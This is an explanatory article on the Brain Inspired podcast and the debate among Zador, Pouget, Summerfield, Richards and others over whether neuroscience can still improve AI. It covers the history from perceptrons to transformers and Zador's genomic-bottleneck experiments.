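# Paul Middlebrooks and the Brain Inspired podcast on whether AI needs neuroscience

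## The podcast, its host and the question

*Brain Inspired* is an interview podcast about neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI). Paul Middlebrooks, a neuroscientist, started it in 2018 and had reached episode 251 by early December 2026. Many of his guests study brains, build AI systems or do both, and he repeatedly asks them some version of whether people need to know how brains work to build an intelligent machine. The field where neuroscience and AI meet is now called NeuroAI. It includes both using brains as a source of ideas for AI and using AI as a tool and model for studying brains.

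### Middlebrooks and his show

Middlebrooks spent more than ten years studying how monkeys make visual decisions, including six as a postdoctoral researcher. For his doctorate, he devised a task that tested whether monkeys could keep track of how well they were doing, and recorded their neurons' activity during it. By the end of his first postdoctoral job, deep learning (training many-layered artificial neural networks by adjusting their connection weights to reduce error) was spreading through computational neuroscience, and he knew little about it. He looked for a podcast on the overlap between deep learning and neuroscience and found none, so he made the one he wanted to hear, as he told the philosopher Andrea Hiott around the end of 2024 in Love & Philosophy's *Academic dissonance, unexpected paths & process*.

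Middlebrooks released a four-minute introduction, *BI 000 Introduction* (2018), on 23 July 2018. His first guest, Steve Potter, followed on 2 August. In the notes to *BI 001 Steven Potter* (2018), Middlebrooks wrote that he had found Potter through a book chapter titled "What Can AI Get from Neuroscience?" In 2015, Potter had struggled to think of cases where neuroscience had helped AI with higher-level ideas, according to the notes in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter*. On the podcast's site, Brain Inspired, Middlebrooks still lists the questions he wants guests to answer. The first is whether great AI requires knowledge of how brains work and, if so, in how much detail.

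He has since gone back to research. In BI 198, a November 2024 episode with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, Middlebrooks introduced himself as someone who does "neuroscience things at Carnegie Mellon University". He also sells an online course that covers artificial networks, learning and their relation to the brain without mathematics or coding. *Neuro-AI*, the course page, promises an overview of what neuroscience and AI can offer each other, though he told Hiott that the course needed updating or removing. The online magazine The Transmitter took him on as a contributor in September 2024 and now promotes the show. The Simons Foundation, which owns the magazine, announced the arrangement in *The Transmitter Partners With World Wide Neuro and Brain Inspired* (2024).

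### Three questions that run together

Conversations on the show drift between three questions: whether neuroscience helped AI in the past, whether it can help now, and whether AI helps neuroscience. Answering one doesn't settle the others. AI could owe its basic design to brain research from 1960 and have nothing more to gain from such research. A neuroscientist can also make excellent use of a network whose designer never read a paper about neurons.

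Hardly anyone on the show doubts that AI helps neuroscience. Some of the help is data analysis. In BI 008, Joshua Glaser compared machine-learning methods for decoding recorded brain activity. In BI 007, Daniel Yamins went further by using an artificial network as a model of the brain areas that recognise objects. Units in successive layers of his network corresponded to neurons in successive stages of the visual system, according to the summaries posted beside Brain Inspired's *BI 010 Adam Marblestone*. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford who also worked at the AI company DeepMind, answered "unequivocally yes" to this question in Brain Inspired's *BI 159 Chris Summerfield* (2023). He added that it is unclear what counts as an explanation of a neural system when the model has a hundred million parameters.

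The dispute is over whether neuroscience helps AI. Summerfield had already appeared on the podcast in January 2021 with Sam Gershman of Harvard, in an episode titled "Neuro for AI?". In *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*, Middlebrooks (2021) asked whether computer scientists and engineers should care about how brains compute, or whether it would just slow them down. Slowing them down is a stronger objection than irrelevance, because engineers who study biology have less time to work on larger models and better data, and a faithful copy of a brain mechanism may run badly on existing chips.

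Part of the disagreement comes from people wanting to build different things. Summerfield argued in BI 159 that debates about how to build AI are pointless until the debaters say what they are trying to build. Someone who wants to recreate a human mind has a much stronger reason to study human minds than someone who wants a program that predicts how proteins fold.

He also thought the two camps often failed to address each other's arguments. Some cognitive scientists insist that networks need explicit built-in structure and look for odd cases where a network without it fails, while some machine-learning researchers dismiss cognitive science because their own models work. Summerfield agreed with Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, that looking for better inductive biases is a machine-learning researcher's everyday work. An inductive bias is built-in structure that makes a system learn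 some things more easily than others. If LeCun is right, both camps already accept that AI needs some built-in structure, and the remaining dispute is whether the brain is a good place to look for it.

### What AI took from the study of brains and animals

The historical record is firmer, though it is more mixed than either side tends to suggest. Stanford's *Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, a course description, opens with the claim that ChatGPT and facial recognition would not exist without neuroscience. That is easiest to defend for the basic unit. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described the neuron as a switch that turns on when its inputs pass a threshold. The unit in a modern network is a close descendant. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function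 f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neural network consists of many such units, usually in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The network stores what it has learned in the weights. The units only loosely resemble real neurons, which send timed electrical pulses and have branching shapes and a chemistry that the formula leaves out.

Setting the weights by hand is hopeless once there are thousands of them, and backpropagation does the job automatically. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog". A formula turns the mistake into a number, the error E. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and uses the chain rule of calculus to find how much E would change if each weight rose slightly. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

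new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over very many examples. The error is an objective function, the quantity a learning system is trained to maximise or minimise.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986. Rumelhart was a psychologist and Hinton had a degree in psychology, which fits Summerfield's point that the people who built the first successful networks had trained in psychology or neuroscience, or openly credited those fields. Still, the method is calculus, and nobody has shown that brains use it.

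The best-documented example of AI borrowing from neuroscience is in vision. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple" cells that responded to an edge at one angle in one spot, and "complex" cells that responded to an edge at that angle anywhere within a small region. They proposed that each complex cell pools the signals of several simple ones. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 neural network, the neocognitron, on this scheme. It alternated layers of feature detectors with layers that tolerated small shifts in position. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar design with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. The convolutional neural network descends from that work. It applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can detect the same kind of edge anywhere. In 2012 a large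 network of this kind won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the deep learning boom.

In BI 198, Zador argued that many vision scientists after Hubel and Wiesel thought that cataloguing what each brain area represents would explain sight, and did not notice how hard the underlying problem was. When Middlebrooks brought up the neocognitron, Zador called it an exception because it was an attempt to put the pieces together and build a vision system.

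With reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the debt is to animal psychology more than to neuroscience. Edward Thorndike found over a century ago that cats repeat the actions that get them out of a box. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put conditioning into an equation, which in simplified form reads

ΔV = α(λ − V)

V is the reward that the animal expects, λ the reward that arrives and α the speed of learning, so an animal learns only to the extent that events surprise it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, both computer scientists, extended the idea in the 1980s to rewards that come at the end of a long chain of actions. Their learning signal compares successive predictions:

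δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The reward just received is r, and γ is a number slightly below one that discounts future rewards. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in a pattern much like δ, with a burst for an unexpected reward and a dip when an expected one does not arrive. Computer scientists had developed the idea from animal experiments, and it then became a theory of dopamine.

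Such resemblances are easy to mistake for influence, and Middlebrooks pressed Summerfield on this in BI 159. Summerfield's book on brains and AI drew parallels between the two fields, but Middlebrooks could not always tell whether the engineers had been paying attention to brains. One of Summerfield's examples was the LSTM, an older network design with gates that control what it keeps in memory. It has a counterpart in theories of working memory, but Summerfield did not know whether its co-inventor Jürgen Schmidhuber would say that neuroscience had inspired him. Meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, is a stronger example. Summerfield traced one form of it directly to ideas about the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, in a paper whose first and senior authors were both neuroscientists.

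Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network that underlies today's large language models, in 2017. It works on text that has been split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network calculates how relevant the others are, turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and blends information from the other tokens in those proportions. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a well-trained network can give "trophy" a large weight when it processes the word "it". The network repeats this process many times, with ordinary layers of units in between, and then predicts the next token.

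In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Zador, whom Middlebrooks describes as "team neuroscience", conceded that transformers are almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI. He said they look very little like anything he expects to find in a brain and succeed because they suit current graphics chips so well. Transformers are still neural networks that learn by backpropagation, so the earlier influence of neuroscience remains. But the step that made language models possible is hard to credit to neuroscience.

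### How the question keeps coming back

Not every episode takes up the question, and the early ones often came at it sideways. A selection:

- 13 September 2018, *BI 009 Blake Richards*: how a single cortical neuron might carry the signal that learning in a deep network requires.
- 18 October 2018, *BI 014 Konrad Kording*: mostly software that detects image fraud in scientific papers, and consciousness.
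- 19 January 2021, BI 095, Summerfield and Gershman: what neuroscience can offer AI.
- 17 March 2021, BI 100.3, 25 past guests: whether scaling can reach human-level AI.
- 26 January 2023, BI 159, Summerfield again: how understanding the brain can help build AI.
- Spring 2024, *BI 187*: a panel on neuroscience and AI at COSYNE, the annual Computational and Systems Neuroscience conference, where its co-founders Zador and Alex Pouget disagreed.
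- September 2024, BI 193, Kim Stachenfeld of Google DeepMind and Columbia University: the exchange between the two fields.
- 11 November 2024, BI 198, Zador: what AI can still learn from evolution, development and animals.
- 9 April 2025, *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*, BI 209: comparing the internal workings of machines and brains.
- 2 September 2026, BI 245, Dan Levenstein: AI models of the sleeping brain, and how transformers compare with brains.
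- 2 December 2026, *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?*, BI 251: whether brains compute at all.

The 2021 survey was about scaling, which means improving AI with larger models, more data and more computing power rather than new principles. GPT-3, an early large language model, had just made scaling look promising. In his notes, which appear in *Explore every episode of the podcast Brain Inspired*, Middlebrooks reported that the vast majority of the guests said scaling was not enough, but that they disagreed about what was missing. Richards and Kording both answered the survey.

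The dates of these answers matter. Summerfield said that the AI in his book was out of date three months after he submitted it. When the publisher asked in mid-2022 whether anything needed updating, he said he would have to rewrite the whole thing, although the neuroscience had held up fine.

The show's subject has also drifted. In The Transmitter's *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Middlebrooks introduced Stachenfeld as someone who embodies the show's "original core focus". He told Hiott that some episodes no longer mention AI. The episode list in The Transmitter's *Brain Inspired* shows that many of the guests in the second half of 2026 came to talk about agency, philosophy or alternatives to the idea of the brain as a computer. Middlebrooks still holds that neuroscience and AI work better together, and he has written that biological detail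 could lead to better AI. He also told Hiott that he had become "of two minds" about using AI to study the mind, which he still finds useful but less exciting than he once did.

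## The case that brains can still improve AI

Tony Zador, who runs a laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor in New York State, told Middlebrooks in BI 198 (November 2024) that AI researchers have good reason to study brains because they mostly want machines that do what people do. He was responding to a comparison often made by people who think AI has no further use for neuroscience. Birds gave people the idea of flying, but nobody designs an airliner by studying them closely. Zador said that a 747 can carry tons of cargo 10,000 miles, which no bird can do, and a computer can multiply numbers that would defeat any person. But he thinks AI researchers are mostly trying to build the equivalent of a bird, one that can fly quietly through a forest on little energy and swoop down to take a fish out of the water, and that to do this they would do well to study birds closely.

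By Zador's count, animal behaviour has been evolving for about 500 million years, and language has existed for at most the last million. People therefore share most of their abilities with animals that never spoke, and he thinks the way to understand people is to study those animals. In Brain Inspired's *BI 125 Doris Tsao, Tony Zador, Blake Richards* (2022), he compared animals to a faster-than-light spaceship left behind by aliens, which engineers would take apart. Like the ship, worms, flies, bees and his own dog already do things that engineers wish their machines could do.

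The argument is stronger about what a machine should be able to do than about how it should do it. A machine can match what a brain does without working the same way. A brain also has to grow from a single cell and run on food, and some of its design may serve only those purposes. Zador accepts part of this. As a graduate student he studied ion channels, the pores that let a neuron fire, and he sees no reason to put them in a machine. He also doesn't think that people building a program to digest legal documents should learn neuroscience. His claim is about machines that can do anything a person can do, and it depends on a bet that scaling will stop bringing improvements before it produces them.

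### Goals that change places

Of the ideas that Zador wants to take from biology, he called the handling of multiple goals the most fundamental. Engineers are good at building a system that minimises a single well-defined error, or loss. When they want it to pursue two goals, they usually add the losses together with fixed weights:

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

Zador thinks this way of representing goals is impoverished and tends to be brittle. Animals reorder their goals as circumstances change. A hungry animal looks for food, but it should stop eating when a predator is about to attack, no matter how hungry it is.

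A hypothetical animal feeding in the open can leave or stay. Leaving brings a hunger loss L₁ and no danger loss, while staying brings a danger loss L₂ and no hunger loss. The animal chooses the option with the smaller total loss.

| Situation | Loss from leaving (L₁) | Loss from staying (L₂) | λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 1 | λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly hungry, faint rustle | 2 | 3 | 4 against 3: stays | 2 against 3: leaves |
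| Starving, diving hawk | 9 | 10 | 18 against 10: stays | 9 against 10: leaves |

With the first pair of weights, the animal sensibly ignores the rustle, but the hawk catches it. With equal weights, it escapes the hawk but abandons its meal at every rustle. No fixed pair gets both cases right, because λ₁ must be more than 1.5 times λ₂ for the animal to ignore the rustle, but less than about 1.1 times λ₂ for it to flee the hawk. An animal can get both right if it puts escape first whenever danger passes a certain level and considers hunger only below that level.

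An engineer could write that rule in, or make the danger score climb steeply near the top, but would have to foresee every such clash. Zador believes that animals have some general architecture that lets evolution add new goals, including social ones, that fit in with the old ones. He does not think anyone knows how it works, so this is more a research question than a proposal. He has in mind a robot that washes his dishes, avoids stepping on him and does something appropriate if the house catches fire. Middlebrooks wondered why anyone would give a machine an animal's goals. Zador replied that the robot's goals would be very different from ours, and that he wanted to borrow only the way animals trade off their goals.

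Zador calls this problem "alignment", which is confusing because most AI researchers use the word for getting an AI system to do what people intend. A system could balance its goals well and still have the wrong ones. Zador's essay in The Transmitter, *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, connects the two senses through a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paper clips because it has a single goal. Giving it more goals would help only if somebody chose the right ones. In BI 198, Zador doubted that people would set out a robot's goals in words, then added that language models might change that. Anthropic was already training its Claude models on written principles.

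### A genome too small for its brain

Zador's most developed idea is based on how much animals can do without learning. Squirrels, for example, don't learn to jump between trees from scratch. In his 2019 essay *A critique of pure learning*, Zador argued that animals function well soon after birth because their genomes encode a blueprint for their brains' wiring, not because they use an undiscovered learning algorithm.

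The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for wiring a brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Cold Spring Harbor with Zador as last author, gives rough estimates. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A full table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome is only about ten times larger, but a list of the connections in the human cortex would need at least 10¹⁵ bits, about five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. Zador finds this encouraging because it limits how complicated the plan of a brain can be. He estimated in BI 125 that the difference between the plans for a human brain and a macaque's would fit on an old floppy disk.

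The paper models this with two artificial networks. A large one does a task, such as reading handwritten digits. A small one represents the genome and is never shown the digits. It takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and predicts the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair of neurons wires up the large network. To train both networks, the researchers let the large one learn for a while, trained the small one to predict the resulting weights, and rebuilt the large one from those predictions. They repeated this cycle 500 times for the digit task. They then measured how well the rebuilt network did "at birth", before any more training.

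The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, which makes a million weights. Ten binary digits are enough to label each neuron, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the small network needs 20 inputs for a pair. Give it layers of 30 and 10 units and a single output, as in one of the paper's designs. Counting one constant per unit, it has

(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 × 1 + 1) = 951 parameters

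That compresses the million weights about 1,050 times. With 2,000 neurons on each side, there would be four million weights, but each label would need only one more digit, which adds 60 parameters. But 951 numbers can generate only a tiny fraction of all possible million-weight networks, and experiments are needed to find out whether that fraction includes any good ones.

The fully trained digit network had 636,010 parameters and correctly read 98% of digits it had not seen before. After 322-fold compression it scored 94% without further training, and after 1,038-fold compression it scored 79%, where guessing would give 10%. Shuvaev and colleagues also tested a convolutional network with about 1.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. It scored 89% when fully trained and 76% after 92-fold compression, again without further training. Zador told Middlebrooks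 that the compressed networks performed almost as well as the originals at factors of 100 and 1,000, which is generous for the digit network at 1,000.

He also said that compression improved transfer, the reuse of what a network learned on one task for another. The paper's results are more mixed. When the researchers moved the photograph network to pictures of house numbers, the compressed version learned as quickly as a full copy of the old weights, although it transferred 92 times fewer numbers. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version learned faster, reaching 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8. But a network that started with an ability to recognize digits learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. Transferring the last two layers of the photograph network also slowed learning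 on house numbers.

Without compression, a simulated running cheetah often earned reward through a trick, such as sliding along on its back. With only 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed network adapted much faster than an uncompressed one that had learned such a trick.

In his essay, Zador suggests that a genomic bottleneck could let AI learn from far less data. The published experiments don't show that yet. On the photographs, the compressed network started out performing better but then improved at the same rate as any other network. Its head start also came from many rounds of training on the same task, which required data too. The savings come from reusing earlier training, and AI companies already do this when they adapt one large language model to many jobs. Zador noted this trend in BI 125. A compressed network may still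 be useful where memory is scarce. In a Cold Spring Harbor press release by Samuel Diamond, Sergey Shuvaev suggested unfolding a language model layer by layer on a phone.

### Learning to use a body

For years Zador tried to ignore development, the process that turns a genome into a brain, because he thought it was a dull list of molecules. He now agrees with the neurobiologist Robin Hiesinger that DNA encodes simple rules which cells apply over and over as the brain grows. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), a follow-up with Blake Richards, moves a little closer to biology by connecting neurons according to their type and partly by chance. Zador and a postdoctoral researcher, Stan Kerstjens, are also growing networks from recursive rules. When Middlebrooks asked whether that would be more efficient, Zador said they were trying to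 find out.

Zador thinks development could help robots, and he argues this by comparing Chihuahuas with Great Danes. The two can mate, so their DNA must be compatible, and he infers that they have nearly the same instructions for building a brain. Yet the Chihuahua's brain learns to control a body of a few pounds, and the Great Dane's a body of up to 200. Zador called this a difference of two orders of magnitude, though for typical dogs it is closer to thirtyfold, which hardly weakens his point. When his own group trained simulated animals to walk and then changed their bodies by 10% or 20%, the walking broke down.

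Zador guesses that a puppy follows a developmental curriculum, solving a series of smaller problems that each prepare it for the next. Machine-learning researchers have tried curricula and mostly lost interest, because finding a good one can take longer than training on the whole task. He thinks the effort would be worthwhile when the same problem recurs in slightly different forms, as it does for a company that keeps designing new robot bodies. His proposed test is to find ten or twenty skills that together take less time to learn than walking does when learned directly, work out the sequence in simulation, and then take each physical robot through it. He said he had made no progress on this.

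He was too pessimistic about the alternatives. He described moving a controller from simulation to a physical robot as basically unsolved, but in 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich had trained a four-legged robot's controller in simulation and sent the robot on an hour-long hike in the Alps. The same year, in *GenLoco*, Gilbert Feng and colleagues trained one controller on many randomly varied simulated bodies, and it worked on real four-legged robots it had not been trained on. Neither group needed a theory of how puppies learn to walk, though the bodies in *GenLoco* varied much less than those of dogs.

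### Energy

Middlebrooks mentioned energy in his introduction to BI 198, and Zador argues in his essay that AI could learn from how little of it the brain uses. A live conversation with ChatGPT, he writes, uses at least 100 times as much power as an entire human brain. Neurons use most of their energy on electrical pulses, and those in the cortex fire only about once every ten seconds. Brains also tolerate noise, while digital chips use a lot of energy making sure that a 0 never turns into a 1.

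*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a leading language model uses around 50 gigawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain would take some 285,000 years to use that much. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, since millions of people share one trained model and a server can hold many conversations at once. Chips that compute with spikes exist, including Intel's Loihi 2, but they need algorithms designed for them. Greater energy efficiency would make AI cheaper to run but not necessarily more capable.

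### Richards on learning and built-in structure

Blake Richards of McGill University organised a conference on neuroscience-inspired AI with Zador and Tsao. His first appearance on the podcast, BI 009 in 2018, instead applied an idea from AI to neuroscience, and was about deep learning in the brain. Backpropagation corrects an early layer using the exact weights of all the later ones. This looks impossible in biology, because an early visual area would need precise information about billions of connections elsewhere in the brain.

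Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, proposed a way around this that uses the shape of the cortex's pyramidal neurons. These cells receive sensory signals on branches near the cell body and feedback from higher areas on distant branches. The researchers simulated 500 such neurons between an input layer and an output layer. They showed the network a handwritten digit and recorded the feedback that reached each neuron's distant branches, then pushed the output towards the correct answer and recorded the feedback again. Each neuron used the difference to adjust its own connections. Although the feedback connections had random weights, the network learned to classify digits better than one with no middle layer.

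This work mainly helps neuroscience, and it can be used against Zador's side as well as for it. If brains learn by something like backpropagation, engineers already have the method. Richards leans towards that view. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards* (2019), he favoured the idea that the brain's learning method scales about as well as backpropagation, partly because people learn so many things evolution could not have prepared them for.

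By BI 125 Richards was looking for something that AI lacked. A person who sees a square, a triangle and a square, then a circle and a diamond, knows at once that a circle comes next. Ordinary networks were bad at applying a rule to new objects like this. Richards suspected that a system needs separate representations for objects and for the relations between them, and that a network could learn the separation. Bakhtiari, Mineault, Richards and colleagues trained a network with two parallel pathways to predict what it would see next (*The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, 2021). One pathway came to resemble the part of mouse visual cortex that deals with what things are, and the other came to resemble the part that deals with where they are and how they move. Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) found that they could control which pathway took which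 role by first training one pathway to estimate the viewer's own motion.

The mouse result is good, but its link to reasoning with rules rested on preliminary data, and AI has since improved at this kind of reasoning in a different way. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a test of inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. The company's GPT-4o had scored about 5%. OpenAI has not reported building in separate pathways for objects and relations, so the separation no longer looks necessary, though it may still help.

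Richards agreed with Zador that most species are born with a great deal of built-in machinery, but he thinks people are mistaken to conclude that engineers should design such machinery for AI by hand. Evolution produced the animal version by optimisation, and in his view fifty years of failed AI research showed that human engineers are bad at designing it themselves. Zador agreed completely. He wants an optimiser to find the starting structure once, so that later networks can reuse it. He would not copy evolution's method, which by his rough estimate needed 10³⁰ organisms.

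This concession avoids an obvious objection but also narrows the case. If an optimiser will find the structure, engineers need fewer facts about brains, perhaps only a few broad constraints such as a small genome. Zador told Middlebrooks that he did not know how to turn neuromodulation, the chemical control of brain states, into a useful principle for machines. But *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop of about seventy people, lists neuromodulation among its near-term goals. So people who think brains can still improve AI disagree about how much AI should borrow from them.

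### How the case looks at the end of 2026

Zador cheerfully admitted in BI 198 that one of his predictions had already failed. Until the week he first tried ChatGPT, he was telling people at DeepMind and Google that a language model could never be any good without grounding, or experience of the things words refer to. His test question was what would go wrong with shoelaces made of uncooked spaghetti. GPT-3.5 failed it, and GPT-4 explained the problem at length. He concluded that language is in some sense a closed system, as the whole numbers are closed under addition, and that the hard part of intelligence lies elsewhere. Zador and colleagues still argue that a child learns "heavy" by lifting things, while a model learns it from text. But they now claim only that this may impose limits that language tests don't reveal, which is much harder to refute.

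His main example was driving. He said in 2024 that self-driving cars did not work that well, and he recalled reading that remote staff had to help Waymo's cars every few minutes. Learner drivers already know how to make sense of a street, while the cars had to learn everything from driving data. Two years later, his view of how well the cars work looks too pessimistic. Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities, and its own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

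Zador's second argument has held up better. He said that even a car with a better average record than human drivers would disappoint people if it made mistakes no person would make. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company explained that its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but so many had asked remote staff for confirmation at once that the requests piled up. Human drivers look around and take turns. Waymo achieved its safety record without copying the brain, though, so it doesn't follow that copying the brain is the cure.

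Vision shows a similar pattern. In 2024 Zador said that artificial vision "kind of" worked on still images. That year, in *Vision language models are blind*, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that leading models that could describe a photograph in detail often could not tell whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. Newer models do much better, so the result is stronger evidence for what Zador said in 2024 than for the same claim today.

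His case is strongest on robots. In May 2026 Zador and colleagues wrote that no machine could crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that the most capable robot in a typical home was a vacuum cleaner. They also wrote that AI "cannot interact with the physical world", which is hard to reconcile with driverless taxis that carry passengers every day. Robots are also getting better at handling objects. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot putting dishes in the sink and tidying bedrooms in homes new to it, though it still made mistakes. The robot ran on a transformer that the company had trained on web data and recordings from other homes and other robots.

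## The case that AI has moved on from neuroscience

At the COSYNE conference in Lisbon in spring 2024, Alex Pouget, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Geneva, agreed with Zador that neuroscience had greatly influenced AI. But he pointed out that every example Zador had given was 40 or 50 years old. He said it was hard to name a modern idea from neuroscience that was influencing AI, while he could list many contributions from AI that had "completely changed the way we do neuroscience". Middlebrooks moderated the discussion and released it as Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024).

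As evidence, Pouget said that neuroscientists go to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but few AI researchers come to COSYNE, a neuroscience conference. Four people from his lab had gone to OpenAI, and he said they did no neuroscience there and skipped talks about it.

He then asked what a public funder, such as the US National Institutes of Health, should do with $100 million. It could fund neuroscience and hope that this led to the next wave of AI, or fund AI researchers to develop theories of the brain and analyse neural data. Pouget thought the second was probably the better investment. Zador objected that $100 million would train only one large language model, but Pouget wasn't proposing to train one. A weakness in his comparison is that the first option might improve AI, while the second would improve neuroscience.

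Neuroscientists also disagree about how much the second option would help. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a split over whether large AI models that predict brain responses will help people understand brains. In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Zador (2026) compared such predictions to epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict the planets' positions without knowing why the planets moved that way.

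### Old ideas and slow ones

Zador replied to Pouget by comparing AI companies to biotech companies, which turn discoveries from university laboratories into products and seldom do much basic research themselves because most of it fails. He said AI companies now plan three to five years ahead, so he wasn't surprised that they had little use for neuroscience. He didn't expect neuroscience to give them a 20% improvement by the following week.

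He granted that scaling might be enough to reach human-level AI, in which case nobody would need to look at brains. He also granted that something might be missing and that engineers might find it without help from neuroscience. But he hypothesizes that current methods will level off, and that engineers will then find that nature has already solved the problem that stopped them.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google Research, was more optimistic than most of the panel. He said good ideas come from where fields meet. Neuroscientists test an idea by checking whether brains use it, AI researchers test it by building something, and he thought each group had learned from the other throughout. He wasn't bothered that the examples were old, since convolutional networks were still the best available in 2017, decades after the experiments on cats that inspired them. He suspected the next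 important idea was already "in the room".

The delay was real, but it may be a poor guide to how long the next one will be. Much of the time between Hubel and Wiesel's experiments and the deep learning boom was spent waiting for faster chips and large collections of labelled photographs. Engineers now have both, so a useful idea from neuroscience should spread faster today than it did in 1980. Funders would also find the argument from delay hard to use, because a field whose ideas are still maturing looks the same as one that has run out of them.

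A later count of citations mostly supports Pouget. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra reported that most of what neuroscience takes from AI is tools, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He also found that the connection was gaining momentum, which would be unexpected on Pouget's account. Citations probably understate neuroscience's older influence on AI, since few engineers who use a convolutional network cite the research on cat vision that helped inspire it.

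Pouget complained that current networks would work just as well as models of insects, because they lack the distinct cell types and layered structure of the mammalian cortex and have hardly any feedback between areas. He still hoped neuroscience might help with this, but said many labs had been trying without producing anything very convincing. If he had to bet on who would influence AI over the next couple of decades, he would choose cognitive scientists, who study the mind through behaviour, and the neuroscientists closest to them.

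### A pendulum or a one-way road

During the panel, Middlebrooks recalled that David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, had compared the relationship between the fields to a pendulum in a debate about four years earlier. Jonathan Pillow of Princeton also thought such things go in phases. Pouget disagreed: "There is no pendulum." He said ideas from machine learning had influenced neuroscience every year since he started in the late 1980s, including the Bayesian methods that came before the current enthusiasm for deep networks. He called the relationship a one-way highway and said he and his cofounders had created COSYNE partly to bring more machine learning into neuroscience.

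Eva Dyer, then at Georgia Tech, agreed in general, but said AI researchers used to ask her how the brain did things, hoping to solve problems they were stuck on. Over the previous two years, as transformers grew, fewer had asked. Her account doesn't show whether they used what she told them.

The pendulum metaphor fits only if something will pull AI back towards neuroscience. In The Transmitter's transcript of BI 193, Stachenfeld called the metaphor attractive "because it makes it feel like it's coming back". Zador, in his reply to Pouget, did at least name something that could do this, a stall in current methods.

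### Why transformers are the hard case

At COSYNE, Zador said that looking closely at neuroscience had led to all the significant advances in AI except transformers, but transformers are a large exception.

Transformers are awkward for him in another way too. Many earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning that they read one word at a time and carried a running summary forward:

h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t))

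Here x(t) is the new word, h(t) is the updated summary, and W and U are tables of learned weights. A listener's brain must also take words in order and carry something forward. But each summary can be calculated only after the previous one, which wastes the capacity of a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once. A transformer can process all the words in a passage at once during training. Engineers therefore made progress partly by giving up a feature that brains have. Pillow suggested that the transformer's successor might be a linear state-space model, which brings back the running summary in a form that chips can handle more efficiently.

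Several people have tried to find the brain in the transformer after all. An audience member said that the concept of attention, the name for the transformer's way of weighing words, probably came from psychology. Agüera y Arcas expected neuroscientists to find that brains perform the multiplication at the heart of it. To process a word, a transformer calculates a "query" q for it, and a "key" k and a "value" v for every word that it might draw on. Leaving out the step that makes the weights add up to one, each of those words contributes

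(q · k) × v

How well a query matches a key controls how much of the value gets through. An ordinary artificial unit only adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total, so it cannot easily make one input control another.

Xaq Pitkow, a theoretical neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Middlebrooks a reason to think that real neurons can multiply. In Middlebrooks (2025), *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains* (BI 219), Pitkow described simulated neurons that receive two separate weighted sums, roughly as a real neuron does on its near and distant branches. When these neurons can also learn how to combine the two sums, he said, multiplication emerges without anyone building it in.

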